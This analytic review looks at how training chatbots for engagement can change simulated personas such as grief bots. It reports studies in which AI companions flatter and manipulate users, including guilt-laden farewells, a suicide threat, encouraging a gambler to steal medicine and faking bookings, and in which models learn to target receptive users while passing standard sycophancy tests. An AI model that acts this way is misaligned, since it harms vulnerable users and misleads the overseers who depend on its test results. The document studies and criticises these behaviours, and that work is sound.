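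Meta's records suggest that changes in a character's style are easier to catch when a program can count them. Nie and colleagues tracked the share of replies that contained emojis. When it jumped in the eleventh and twelfth versions, they changed the annotators' guidelines and the training data, and it came down again. The characters also overused stock phrases, with "OMG" at a rate of 4.14%, "LOL" at 3.3% and "mind blown" at 3.2%. The team wrote software to remove such repetition from the training data and cut it by 60%. To catch a simulated mother's drift, a company would need a record of how the real mother talked, and someone would have to compare each new version with it.

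The daughter can make that comparison from memory, and her reactions can slightly counter the push toward warmth. If the simulation calls her "sweetie" and she presses retry or gives up, the company's data will include slight evidence in favor of the old manner. But her account is one of perhaps millions that shape a shared model, and if she leaves, the data won't show whether she found the mother too warm or too cold.

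She may also put up with more mistakes than one would expect. In the study by Manning and colleagues, a single wrong greeting ended the illusion for one man, but other participants carried on past small mistakes. One woman's simulated grandmother used Spanish endearments that the real one would not have used. The woman said that this took something away, but that "you just take it with a grain of salt". A character that changes a little with each release would mostly make small mistakes like these.

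The daughter's memory of her mother may shift too. *Remember You* (2026), a study of people who use deadbots, found that users kept reworking their memories of the dead over long conversations, and that the chatbot's emotionally resonant stories gradually became more prominent than factual recollection. If this happened to her, she would be checking the simulation against a memory it had helped to form. The finding relies on what users told researchers, and nobody had recorded their memories before they started, so it suggests that memories shift but doesn't measure how far.

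### Evidence from products with real users

Meta's characters provide the closest thing to a public record of drift. A language model judged their replies to a set of test conversations, and the share with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60% over 15 versions trained for engagement. Nie and colleagues welcomed this as an improvement and described the newer replies as more uplifting and supportive.

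The 15-point rise in positive sentiment isn't enough to show that the mother's drift happens in real systems. That measure includes cheerfulness, and a loving parent can be gloomy. The team changed many things between versions, including the annotators' instructions, so the rise may not come from the engagement signals. The characters also followed their written descriptions more closely by the end, but they could do that while becoming more positive, because a description such as "reserved" allows a wide range of behavior.

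If fidelity itself brought people back, training for retention would also protect the likeness. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2024) studied whether it does in *Unveiling the Secrets of Engaging Conversations*, using data from a public role-playing platform. Between July and November 2023, they collected 53 pairs of models from A/B tests in which one model retained more users than the other on at least six days out of seven. Each model had at least 140 new users a day for at least a week. The researchers sampled 1,000 conversations from each model and scored them on nine features, using GPT-4 for those that needed judgement. They then tested whether the models with higher retention scored higher on each feature more consistently than chance would explain.

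According to the abstract, how well a chatbot embodies its role has limited influence on retention, but the detailed results are more mixed. Matching the character's personality and expressing personal feelings and opinions both made a significant difference, while matching the facts of the character's life, such as birthday, family and career, did not. Those facts came up in only 14.2% of the excerpts, compared with 87.5% for personality. A simulated mother might therefore lose some users if she had the wrong temperament, but none if she misremembered her wedding.

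This is the best evidence that retention could pull a character back towards its description, and it deserves some weight, but it only partly applies to a grief bot. GPT-4 judged personality against a written profile rather than a real person, and the users were mostly making up stories. One of the published sample conversations is about a dragon at school whose fellow pupils take it for a demon. Users who want a character like this to match its description may be quite different from people who talk to a simulated mother and want her to be kind.

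Empathy had no significant effect on retention, which counts against the assumption in the example of the simulated mother that warmth keeps people coming back. Zhang and colleagues noticed that users often feigned emotions to suit the plot, so a sympathetic answer was only one of several good ones. These users resemble the example's "everyone else" more than its comfort-seekers, but the result still suggests that warmth won't improve retention on every product.

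Reply length, however, had the strongest effect of the nine features, and some of the better models averaged more than 100 words per reply. If that held for grief bots, training one for retention would make it talkative even if the woman it simulated had given short answers, whether or not the training changed how affectionate it was.

All of these results are correlations. The models differed in their underlying systems and their training, so a model that wrote longer replies may also have been better in ways that nobody scored. Zhang and colleagues also looked at each feature separately, although several probably occur together. Longer replies, for example, leave more room for describing gestures and surroundings, which was also linked to retention.

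*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* deals more directly with affection. Its finding that romantic messages came before conversations more than twice as long rests on the logs of 19 people who reported that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The logs contain 391,562 messages, mostly exchanged with or written by GPT-4o, and a single participant supplied nearly a third of them. For each type of message, the researchers fitted an equation of this form:

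log(messages left) = *a* + *b* × (1 if the message is of this type, 0 if not) + *c* × (fraction of the conversation completed) + error

Conversations continued more than twice as long after a message showing romantic interest as after other messages at the same relative point. The number exp(*b*) is this ratio.

The word "follows" makes this sound more causal than it is. A message halfway through a 100-message conversation has 50 messages to go, while one halfway through a 1,000-message conversation has 500. Comparing messages at the same relative point is therefore roughly the same as comparing the total lengths of their conversations. The regression shows that romantic messages were more common in long conversations, but it can't show that those conversations would have been shorter without them.

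Other explanations are possible. Someone who is infatuated with a chatbot, or very lonely, may write both more romantically and for longer. The affection often started with the user. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages. The study also had no comparison group of people unharmed by chatbots. It describes its results as correlations when discussing open questions, but goes further in its conclusion, stating that relational themes "promoted" extremely long conversations.

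The difference affects what a company releases. A chatbot trained to be more romantic would do better in an A/B test if the romance prolonged conversations. If the romance merely accompanied long conversations, the chatbot would gain nothing, and a company that tested properly would have no reason to keep it. An experiment that randomly assigned affectionate and reserved replies would show which explanation is right. Companies are well placed to run one, but outside researchers would struggle to justify it for people as troubled as these 19.

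### What else changes when a model becomes warmer

A warmer simulated mother would be less of a problem if nothing but her tone changed. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether training can change tone alone in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT and told GPT-4o to make the 3,667 replies warmer without changing their meaning or facts. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and asked the original and warm versions the same questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

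The warm versions made more mistakes on all four sets of questions. The increase averaged 7.4 percentage points and was largest for medical questions, at 8.6 points. When the researchers added a sentence expressing the user's sadness, the gap between the warm and original versions widened to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness made no significant difference.

The warm models were also more sycophantic. When users mentioned a wrong belief along with the question, the warm versions' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. In one example, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The original model gently corrects them, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

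Retraining can damage a model in many ways, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether warmth itself caused the errors. They retrained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, which was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates ranging from 3 points higher to 13 points lower. Except for the smallest, the warm models scored nearly as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. A company that relied on such tests would probably not notice the increase in errors.

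The cold models lost little or no accuracy, which is mildly good news for anyone who wants a faithful simulation of a brisk parent. The results for warmth are more worrying. Suppose the daughter writes that she has been low since the funeral and might as well stop taking her blood pressure tablets, because they do nothing anyway. Her real mother would have told her not to be so silly. The message combines sadness with a mistaken belief about medicine, and the warm models did badly under those conditions. A simulation that had drifted towards warmth might say "darling" more often and be less likely to tell her that she was wrong. Both changes would make it less like her mother, who had a habit of contradicting people.

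The models in these experiments differ from a grief bot in some ways. Ibrahim and colleagues changed the manner of ordinary assistants and explicitly distinguished this from having a model play a particular person. They made the models warmer by giving them warm examples to copy, whereas retention training would reward whatever brought users back, which might produce a different kind of warmth with different side effects. The five models also date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at being both kind and correct.

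The researchers found similar but weaker and less consistent effects when they simply instructed three of the models to be warm. This suggests that a grief bot whose description calls for a loving, supportive parent could have some of the same problems even before any training on users' behaviour.

The reason warmth and error go together is still uncertain. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people often soften the truth to be kind, so models learn the two habits together from human writing. They also suggest that people who rate chatbots' replies may reward warmth over correctness. If the pairing comes from the training examples, different examples might break it. The researchers propose using conversations in which someone disagrees warmly but honestly, as a skilled therapist might. Many mothers' conversations with their children could also serve as examples.

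### What mourners want from the simulation

Whether the drift is a loss depends partly on what the daughter wanted from the simulation. Manning and colleagues found that participants wanted different things from the same kind of chatbot, and that the same reply could please one person and put off another.

Some users wanted the simulation to resemble the person who had died. One woman was struck that its endearments suited her family's culture. But terms the dead person would never have used, such as "champ" or "sweetie", created distance even when the rest of the message was fine. One would expect generic endearments from a model that has learned to be warm with everybody, so these users would probably be the first to notice the drift and the most disappointed by it.

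Others wanted comfort. One man asked his simulated grandfather whether he was on the right path in life. Another participant remembered being asked, "Are you taking care of your heart, not just everyone else's?" and wondered where the question had come from. It contained no information about the dead man and could have come from almost any friendly chatbot, but the participant took it as a sign of attention. A user like this might welcome a warmer simulation without asking whether it was accurate.

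A few participants wanted to finish or repair something in the relationship. One woman said she was "getting the closure I needed so bad". Another thanked her simulated grandmother for keeping a childhood promise to visit her after death. Manning and colleagues report that some also hoped to say things they had never said while the person was alive. None of the participants they describe asked outright for a kinder version of the person they had lost, but a daughter whose mother seldom said she loved her might want very much to hear it now.

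A service can honestly offer a user a warmer simulation of her mother if it does so openly. If she changed the description from "reserved" to "more affectionate than she really was", she would know that she had added the warmth herself. Drift caused by training could produce the same sentences without her knowing why. If the simulation told her "I was always so proud of you", she might think her mother's letters and messages had revealed this, when the sentence had become likely because other people's replies to other characters had rewarded it. This could mislead a user who wants comfort as easily as one who wants a likeness, and perhaps more easily, since a user who wants comfort has less reason to check.

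A single session can't show which of these wishes would last. A daughter might love the warmer simulation for a week and then miss her real mother's dry remarks, or she might at first test how closely it resembles her mother and later want only to be soothed.

These wishes also look different in a company's data. The woman who wants to be soothed may come back every night and write a great deal, while the one who wants a likeness may get ten minutes and a brisk goodnight, so her sessions are short even when the simulation is excellent. And if a daughter says what she never managed to say to her mother, feels better and doesn't open the app again, the company will count her as a user it failed to keep.

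## Why a system rewarded for conversation resists goodbyes

The real mother in the running example ended phone calls herself, and a faithful simulation would sometimes do the same. It would also let the daughter go when she said goodnight. Training on conversation length discourages both habits. This effect follows almost directly from how the label is defined, whereas whether the training makes a character warmer depends on what users like.

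### How the label scores a goodbye

Under Chai's continuation rule, the last *K* replies in a conversation fail and the others succeed, so a conversation with *n* replies from the chatbot has a total score of:

successes = *n* − *K*

Every conversation has the same number of failures, and they always fall on what the chatbot said at the end, so the total score rises only if the conversation gets longer. A gracious goodbye that lets the user leave therefore gets a 0. With *K* set to 1, a reply that delays her gets a 1 even if her next message only repeats that she has to go.

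Most replies to "Night, Mum" will score badly, since most people who say goodnight then leave. But training and best-of-*N* selection compare replies to the same message, so a gracious reply can still lose to one that keeps more people talking. Suppose "Night, love. Sleep well" brings another message 10% of the time, and "Before you go, there's something I never told you" brings one 40% of the time. The second reply is a hook, which gives someone who is leaving a reason to stay. It scores higher on average, even though it usually fails.

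If 5% of the chatbot's drafts at this point are hooks and the reward model always scores them highest, the daughter gets a hook 19% of the time with best-of-4 selection and 56% of the time with best-of-16. Training the weights with *β* at 0.1 would multiply the odds of a hook by exp(0.3/0.1), or about 20, and raise the share of hooks from 5% to 51%. In the earlier example, training with the same *β* raised the share of warm replies only from 20% to 31%, because the gap in reward was 0.06 instead of 0.30. Replies differ little in reward in the middle of a conversation, when most people will answer almost anything, but they differ more when someone is about to leave, because the reply may determine whether she goes.

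Goodbyes are rare in the data, but a large company's dataset still contains many of them. If a typical conversation contains 20 replies and 15% of conversations end with an explicit farewell, about one reply in 133 answers a goodbye. A dataset like Chai's, with 50 million examples, would contain about 375,000 such replies.

The mother's own closing line scores even worse than a polite answer to a goodbye. "Right, I'll let you get on" invites the daughter to leave when she might have stayed, so she almost never replies to it, whereas she does reply to "And what did your sister say?" A simulation trained on this label would tend to stop ending calls, even if it never produced a hook.

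Other signals can push the opposite way, as hearts did when Meta trained its assistant on them.

### When the cost comes later

A hook can annoy people, and they may not come back. Whether a reward reflects this depends on how long a period it covers.

Take a hook that holds 30% of departing users for five more messages. It earns 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 messages per goodbye. Suppose it also adds one percentage point to the chance that the user never returns, and that a user who stays is worth another 200 messages. The expected loss is 0.01 × 200 = 2 messages, so the hook costs more than it earns. In general, a hook pays when

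share held × extra messages > added chance of losing the user × future messages

A reward that stops at the end of the session counts only the conversation a hook adds to that session, so it favours any hook that keeps the user talking. A reward that covers the user's whole future also counts the conversation lost later, so it discourages a hook that loses more than it gains.

The next table uses the same numbers for a daughter who sends ten messages every evening and then says goodnight. Without hooks, she has a 5% chance each evening of leaving for good.

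| | Gracious goodbyes | A hook every evening |
|---|---|---|
| Messages per evening | 10 | 11.5 |
| Chance each evening of leaving for good | 5% | 6% |
| Average number of evenings | 20 | 16.7 |
| Total messages | 200 | 192 |
| Still using it after 30 days | 21% | 16% |

A one-evening test would show a 15% gain from the hook. After a month, the hook would still be ahead on total messages, with 162 per user against 157, because the losses take time to add up. It would fall behind only at about six weeks. A company that looked at day-30 retention would have noticed the damage sooner. If a model let people leave gracefully, Chai's twelve-hour screening might have eliminated it before the month-long test could show its advantage.

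Rewarding the system over a longer period only partly solves the problem. In this example, the hook lowers the long-run reward because it raises the risk of departure by a full point. If it raised the risk by less than three quarters of a point, it would increase the reward over any period. A long-run reward therefore removes the hooks that drive users away but keeps those that users don't mind or don't notice.

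### How companion apps answer a goodbye

The main evidence on real products comes from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), by the Harvard researcher De Freitas with Zeliha Oğuz-Uğuralp and Ahmet Kaan-Uğuralp. They first checked whether people say goodbye to software. Between 11% and 20% of users did, depending on the dataset, according to Harvard Gazette, and more than half did after long conversations on some apps. De Freitas called the farewell a "voluntary signal" that the user is about to go, and an app that earns money from engagement gets no clearer warning.

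The team then audited six apps. GPT-4o wrote the user's side of each conversation. After four exchanges, the researchers sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." They collected 200 replies to these farewells from each app, 1,200 in all, and two people sorted them into six tactics.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
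| Claiming to be hurt | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% |
| Pressing for an answer | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
| Offering something to stay for | "By the way I took a selfie today" | 16% |
| Holding the user back | "No, you're not going." | 13% |
| Carrying on as if nobody had said goodbye | (no set wording) | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used several tactics at once.

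PolyBuzz used at least one manipulative tactic in 59% of its replies and Talkie in 57%. Replika followed with 31%, Character.AI with 26.5% and Chai with 13.5%. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellness product, and none of its 200 replies was manipulative.

Across the five companion apps other than Flourish, an average of 37.4% of replies were manipulative, or 374 out of 1,000. Another version of the paper gives 43%, possibly because it also excludes Chai, which would leave 347 manipulative replies out of 800 (43.4%). Including all six apps would lower the average to 31%. The result depends heavily on which apps are included, and none of these averages describes companion apps in general.

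The count also depends on the definition. The largest category includes replies like "You're leaving already?", which a polite host might say. If every reply of that kind were excused, at least 246 of the 1,000 would still count, including those in which the character claimed to be hurt or tried to stop the user from leaving. The audit also covers only new users, in conversations of four exchanges. A character that has talked to somebody every night for a year might behave better or worse.

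### What the hooks do to people

To find out whether the tactics work, De Freitas ran three experiments, with 3,458 American adults in the final analysis. In one, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion the team had built on GPT-4. The software then prompted them to say goodbye, and Jessie answered with either a plain farewell or one of five lines modelled on tactics from the audit. The team left out the tactic of ignoring the goodbye. Participants could stop at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

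In another experiment, 1,137 new participants read a single exchange with an imaginary app and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using it. The table combines results from both experiments.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to quit, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
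| Grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| "I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

Every hook raised all the measures of engagement. The headline result, up to 14 times more messages, comes from the "one more thing" line. That multiple is large partly because people who got a plain farewell sent almost no messages. The hook added three or four messages and less than a minute and a half. That is small for one evening, but it might add up across an app with 20 million users.

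The people who stayed were mostly not enjoying it. In 75% of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, participants repeated that they intended to leave. "You can't stop me," one wrote. About 43% of the conversations included a polite or softened reply, and 15% included a hostile one.

Questionnaires suggested that people kept talking out of curiosity or anger. Curiosity explained much of the effect of "one more thing", while anger was linked to more messages and words but no more time, which is consistent with quick retorts. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the extra engagement. This evidence is weaker than the comparison between replies, because people reported their feelings afterwards and the experiment did not assign those feelings at random. However, a third experiment with 1,160 people supports it. The "one more thing" line raised curiosity by at least 15 points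 out of 100 and did not change enjoyment. It also worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

By the inequality above, only a short-sighted reward would favour some of the hooks. Pleading drew 0.7 more messages than a plain farewell but raised the intention to quit by 24 points, so a company that cared about next month should want to remove it. The "one more thing" line might pass any test, because it drew the most messages and did not raise the intention to quit at all.

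De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are poor at noticing this kind of manipulation. That slightly overstates the data, since readers did rate the "one more thing" line as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, though they didn't hold it against the app. The April 2026 summary of the research adds that curiosity was less effective at keeping people talking when they perceived an intent to manipulate them. A user who has seen the trick many times might therefore become immune to it or leave, as De Freitas suggested to Karpas, but no one in these experiments saw it more than once.

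Intending to quit an imaginary app is also very different from deleting a real one that knows personal details about you. In the chat experiment, participants said goodbye because the software told them to, and some may have been happy to continue. Because participants were randomly assigned, it is still clear that the replies caused the difference, but the size of the effect could be quite different among people who really wanted to leave.

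### Goodbyes in longer relationships

Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, studied people who had known their companions for much longer. They spent about an hour interviewing each of 16 young adults from seven countries who were or had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot. The relationships had lasted from a month to two years. After the interviews, 13 of the participants spent up to a week adding screenshots of old conversations to a shared board, in answer to prompts about moments such as bedtime chats.

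Participants described companions that kept ending their turns with questions. One man told his companion that he felt a bit down, and then that talking had helped. The conversation could have stopped there, but the companion asked him to describe the feeling and offered to sweet-talk him for a while. Another man said only that he was tired of studying, and his companion wondered whether he would stop talking to it when his life got better. He stayed to ask what it was worried about.

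Some of the strongest resistance came when users wanted to end the relationship. A woman who had decided to delete Replika after her exams said the farewell conversation "made me second-guess everything". When another woman tried to break up with a jealous character on Character.AI, it threatened to kill itself. She left anyway, and told the researchers she was now scared to try a relationship with an AI again. The threat was a hook in the sense of the earlier example, but it failed to keep her and probably put her off competing apps as well.

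One companion did let its user go when he left for school. It told him to enjoy his day and added, "tonight, when you're done studying, I want to hear how it all went". Chen and Hiniker count this as coaxing, which seems a bit harsh, since many mothers say the same to their children. But a long-run reward would probably favour such a reply, because it loses a few messages now and makes the next visit more likely. A company that measured only session length would undervalue it.

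Interviews with sixteen people can't show how common this is. The researchers recruited through Reddit, RedNote and Discord and also approached people who had posted publicly about their companions, so dramatic stories were probably more likely to be included. Participants chose which screenshots to share, and the researchers asked them directly about conflict, though also about moments of closeness. The study adds to the audit by showing that clinging can continue well beyond the first four exchanges and can affect people who know they are talking to software.

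### Where clinging replies come from

Companion apps use the kinds of hooks that rewards for conversation favour, but that doesn't show the rewards produced them. Chen and Hiniker come close to saying they did when they write that companions "are designed to hold onto their users", but they studied conversations, as did De Freitas. Several other things could have produced the same hooks.

Language models learn from human writing, which is full of people who don't want to be left. In romance novels, film scripts and online role-play, lovers beg and jealous men block doorways. The arm-grabbing reply put its action between asterisks, a convention of online role-play. Ordinary manners could explain many of the milder replies, since people often say goodbye several times before anybody leaves.

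In the Jessie experiment, the researchers scripted only her first answer to the goodbye. In at least one conversation, she then went on pleading, with lines such as "Don't I matter to you at all?" Jessie ran on GPT-4 with instructions to imitate a companion app, and the team had not trained her to keep anyone talking. One needy line was apparently enough to make the model produce more.

Character descriptions are another possible source. A user wrote the character that threatened suicide and based him on a mentally ill character from a book, so the threat may have been in character. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the auditors picked popular characters shown on the screen, and a possessive boyfriend may be popular because he is possessive. If an app displays its most-used characters first, users' engagement could make clinging characters more prominent without anyone training a model.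 Descriptions are unlikely to be the full explanation, though, because Character.AI has a huge catalogue of user-written characters and still produced fewer manipulative farewells than Replika, which has a single companion.

A company could also deliberately tell its characters to end every message with a question or to act sad when the user leaves. Chen and Hiniker interviewed a woman whose companion sent her notifications while she was visiting her real boyfriend, asking why she was with someone else. A model may have written the words, but someone at the company had to build a feature that messages people who aren't using the app. Another participant's companion would angrily block her during arguments, and she used up her free messages trying to win him back and had to pay for more. That looks profitable, but outsiders can't tell whether anyone planned it.

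The differences between apps don't fit a simple explanation based on training. Chai is the only company in the audit known to have trained reward models on whether users continue, yet it had the lowest rate of the five companion apps. This may be because Chai also trained on retries and cared about month-long retention, which should penalise hooks that annoy people. Its systems had also probably changed a lot since 2023, and the auditors reached Chai through a programming interface instead of the app. Still, a ranking predicted from published training methods would have been wrong. Business models fit the ranking slightly better. Talkie, near the top, makes most of its money from advertising, which rewards long visits, but with five apps that could easily be a coincidence.

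The mixture of tactics also looks more like something a model picked up from human conversation than the result of a search for whatever works. A well-optimised system should have settled on offering the user "one more thing" to stay for, which held people longest and annoyed them least. Yet such offers made up only 16% of the manipulative replies, while the most common tactic, suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, was one of the weakest in the experiment. The difference between tactics would be smaller if training only recorded whether users wrote back, not how much they wrote, but the mixture would still be surprising.

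Flourish shows that a companion app doesn't have to resist goodbyes. De Freitas takes this as support for the view that a product's purpose shapes its behaviour. That may be right, but Flourish is only one app, and it may also differ from the others in its model, its instructions and its lack of jealous characters.

Clinging can also appear in general assistants, which aren't built for companionship. Six of the 16 people in the interview study had their relationships with products such as ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok, and the companion that brought up whether its user would stop talking to it was ChatGPT. But the makers of general assistants also train on people's ratings and have their own interest in users returning.

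De Freitas and his co-authors acknowledge the gap, listing model optimisation, developers' prompts and side effects of fine-tuning as possible causes and leaving the question to future research. But elsewhere in the paper they write that their audit confirms that some platforms "actively exploit" farewells, which is a stronger claim than the audit can support.

A company could find out why its own characters resist goodbyes with a simple test. Chai could send the same 200 goodbyes to the same characters with its reward model switched on and then off. If the characters made far fewer attempts to keep the user talking with it off, the reward model's selection of replies was producing those attempts. If the attempts continued, the company could remove the character descriptions, then its own general instructions, and see what remained. Outsiders can look for rougher evidence. If the cause is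 training on continuation, characters should ask more questions throughout a conversation and stop ending chats themselves. If it is borrowed melodrama, the resistance should be concentrated in melodramatic characters. If it is a script, characters with nothing else in common should use similar wording. No public study seems to have made these comparisons.

The incentive matters even if it didn't create the clinging replies. A model may pick up "Please don't leave" from a novel, but if a company judges its versions by session length, its data gives it no reason to remove the line, and the experiments suggest that keeping it would bring a small gain. Rewarding conversation probably protects clinging replies and, if training went on long enough, would probably increase them. It is unknown how many of the 374 replies in the audit came about that way.

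### Leaving a simulated parent

None of these studies tested grief bots. The experiments may understate the problem there, because guilt played no part in them. De Freitas had expected this, since guilt usually requires an established closeness and the participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. A daughter has known her mother's voice all her life, so if a simulation of her mother answered "Night, Mum" with "I do get lonely when you go", she might stay out of guilt. She might also be disgusted and delete the app, especially if her real mother would never have said such a thing.

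The daughter also has two kinds of goodbye. One is the nightly goodnight, after which she expects to return. The other comes when she decides that she has had enough of the simulation or no longer needs it. A hook affects the long-run reward very differently in the two cases. At bedtime, it risks driving away a user who would otherwise have come back, which is why it lowered the long-run reward in the earlier example. When she says she is leaving for good, the company has already lost her, so a hook puts almost no future messages at risk. If pleading changed the minds of just 5% of such people, and each person who stayed sent another 200 messages, it would add an average of ten messages per farewell.

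Rewarding conversation over a longer horizon would teach a simulated mother to let her daughter go to bed, but it could also teach her to beg when her daughter tries to leave for good. A reward model with access to the conversation could learn to tell these two goodbyes apart, since "Night, Mum" is easy to distinguish from "I don't think I need this any more".

*Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, 2024) explores such endings through three invented services. The two Cambridge researchers used design fiction, a method that involves inventing a plausible product and thinking through what would happen to the people around it. Their scenarios are therefore arguments about what could go wrong, not evidence that it has, although they chose products that companies could already build and sell legally.

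In one scenario, a 35-year-old woman named Bianca uses a service called MaNana to simulate her grandmother Laura, who died seven years earlier. Bianca is no longer grieving, but she misses Laura and wants her company, which makes her a comfort-seeking user much like the daughter. When she comes to feel that the service is disrespecting Laura's memory, she wants to end the simulation in a meaningful way. She can stop using the app, but it gives her no way to say goodbye because the company has never thought about how a user would do that.

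In a harder case, a father secretly pays a service called Stay for a long subscription to a simulation of himself, hoping it will comfort his children after he dies. One child ignores it and receives a stream of messages in his voice. Another talks to it, finds it exhausting and feels guilty about what would become of it if she stopped. Neither can simply cancel, because the contract was between their father and the company.

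Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska distinguish the "data donor", whose messages and recordings go into the simulation, from the "service interactant", who is meant to talk to it. In most companion apps the same person talks and pays, so a user who has had enough can hurt the company by leaving. In Stay the father has paid in advance, so the company loses no money when his children leave. The company's fear of losing customers therefore no longer restrains a system trained on long-run reward.

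However, the usual incentive to resist goodbyes is also weaker. Once the company has been paid, every conversation costs it money, so if it cared only about profit, it would prefer that the children never open the app. It would keep sending messages only if it hoped for renewals, reported activity to investors, or used the same engagement-trained model and notification system as its other products. In the scenario as written, the contract and the children's feelings are enough to trap them, even without the effects of training.

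Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska recommend that providers develop sensitive procedures for retiring a deadbot and require consent from both the person it imitates and the people who will talk to it. Consent at the start would have spared the children in the Stay scenario. It would help the daughter less, because she chose her simulation freely and may want to leave it two years later, after training has changed how it responds when she says she wants to leave.

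## How the persona adapts to the users who most want comfort

In the calculations so far, every user had the same simulated mother. But a company can present a different mother to each user with a single set of weights, because the model's replies depend on the text it reads. A daughter who writes "I miss you tonight" gets a different reply than a teenager who asks for a ghost story.

Training can widen the gap because the reward *r*(*x*, *y*) in the formula given earlier depends on the conversation *x* as well as the reply *y*. If warm replies bring people back after conversations about loss but drive them away from games about pirates, the trained model will be warmer when users talk about loss and cooler when they play pirate games, even if nobody writes a rule about lonely people.

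In the earlier example, warm replies made comfort-seekers 15 points more likely to return and everyone else 5 points less likely. If comfort-seekers were 20% of the data and the reward model couldn't tell the groups apart, a round of training cut warm replies from 20% to 13%. Now suppose that a cue, such as a mention of loneliness, appears in 80% of comfort-seekers' conversations and 10% of the others'. With the same *β* of 0.02, training gives a different result:

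| Conversations | Share of all conversations | Comfort-seekers among them | Warm replies after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the cue | 24% | 67% | 94% |
| Without the cue | 76% | 5% | 3% |
| All | 100% | 20% | 25% |

A company that tracked only the average would see warm replies rise from 20% to 25%, while the daughter would get warm replies from her mother nearly all the time.

Warmth increases average engagement when comfort-seekers make up more than a quarter of the users who show a cue, so the persona can adapt to even a tiny minority if the cue is precise enough. If comfort-seekers were only 2% of all users, they would make up 14% of those showing the cue in the table, which is too few. If only one in 200 of the other users showed the cue, comfort-seekers would make up 77%.

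Reward models respond to users' moods. Nie and colleagues found that the ones Meta trained on user signals relied too heavily on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation and too little on the latest reply.

### An experiment with receptive users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a chatbot could learn in training to find such a minority, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with eight billion weights and ordinary safety training. Another language model played the users and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on both, and repeated the process with each new version until the ratings levelled off. Unlike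 DPO, their training method, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, needs only a good or bad label for each reply.

They built four settings, with about 128,000 opening situations between them.

| Setting | The user's situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | Wants support for a harmful urge, such as gambling | Encourage the urge |
| Booking assistance | Wants a ticket or a table, but the booking tool fails | Pretend the booking worked, or talk the user out of it |
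| Action advice | Is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking | Leave out the risks, so that more users try it |
| Political questions | Holds a strong political opinion | Agree, however extreme the opinion |

At first, every simulated user rewarded this behaviour, and the chatbot learned it within a few rounds. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards wrote that she was thinking of selling medicine from work to pay for more. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice.

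Many real people who ask for help with gambling would hate such an answer, so the team divided the therapy users into receptive users, who gave high ratings to harmful encouragement, and others, who preferred sound advice. Each conversation began with notes, presented as the chatbot's memory, that described receptive users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were receptive, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful urges while still giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

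A companion app is unlikely to store a note that a user is gullible, so the follow-up tests, in which half the users were receptive, are more relevant to real products. When the researchers removed the notes but left fairly clear hints in the user's message, the chatbot learned to target receptive users faster than before. When the message contained few hints, the chatbot struggled to tell the groups apart after one message but did so easily after two. The researchers then gave both groups identical openings, so the chatbot could tell them apart only from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with receptive users and in 20% of conversations with the others, whom it had evidently misjudged.

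In the strangest version, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for receptive users and blue for the others. The chatbot learned this cue faster than the one about gullibility, possibly because the word "gullible" had made a safety-trained model more careful. Training can therefore attach a style to any detail that happens to go with a reward. The simulated mother, for example, might learn to soothe anyone whose message begins with "Mum", whether or not they want to be soothed.

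### What tests and safeguards missed

Williams and colleagues ran the trained models through standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. The sycophancy tests check, for instance, whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question after the user suggests a wrong one. Scores often barely changed, even for models trained only on receptive users. The scores of the therapy model trained with 2% receptive users were no different from the original model's. The tests presumably contained few of the cues that triggered the harmful replies.

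The team then added ordinary safety examples to the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful encouragement in therapy conversations. But they improved the model's test scores, so a company that relied on those scores would have thought the problem was getting better.

Filtering worked somewhat better. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, screened out harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried having it judge them using a general instruction, a list of principles or a five-point scale. In another version, they used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. These filters often reduced the harm, but none was best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering could stop the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but it learned to discourage people from booking instead, which kept ratings up and was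 harder for GPT-4o-mini to detect.

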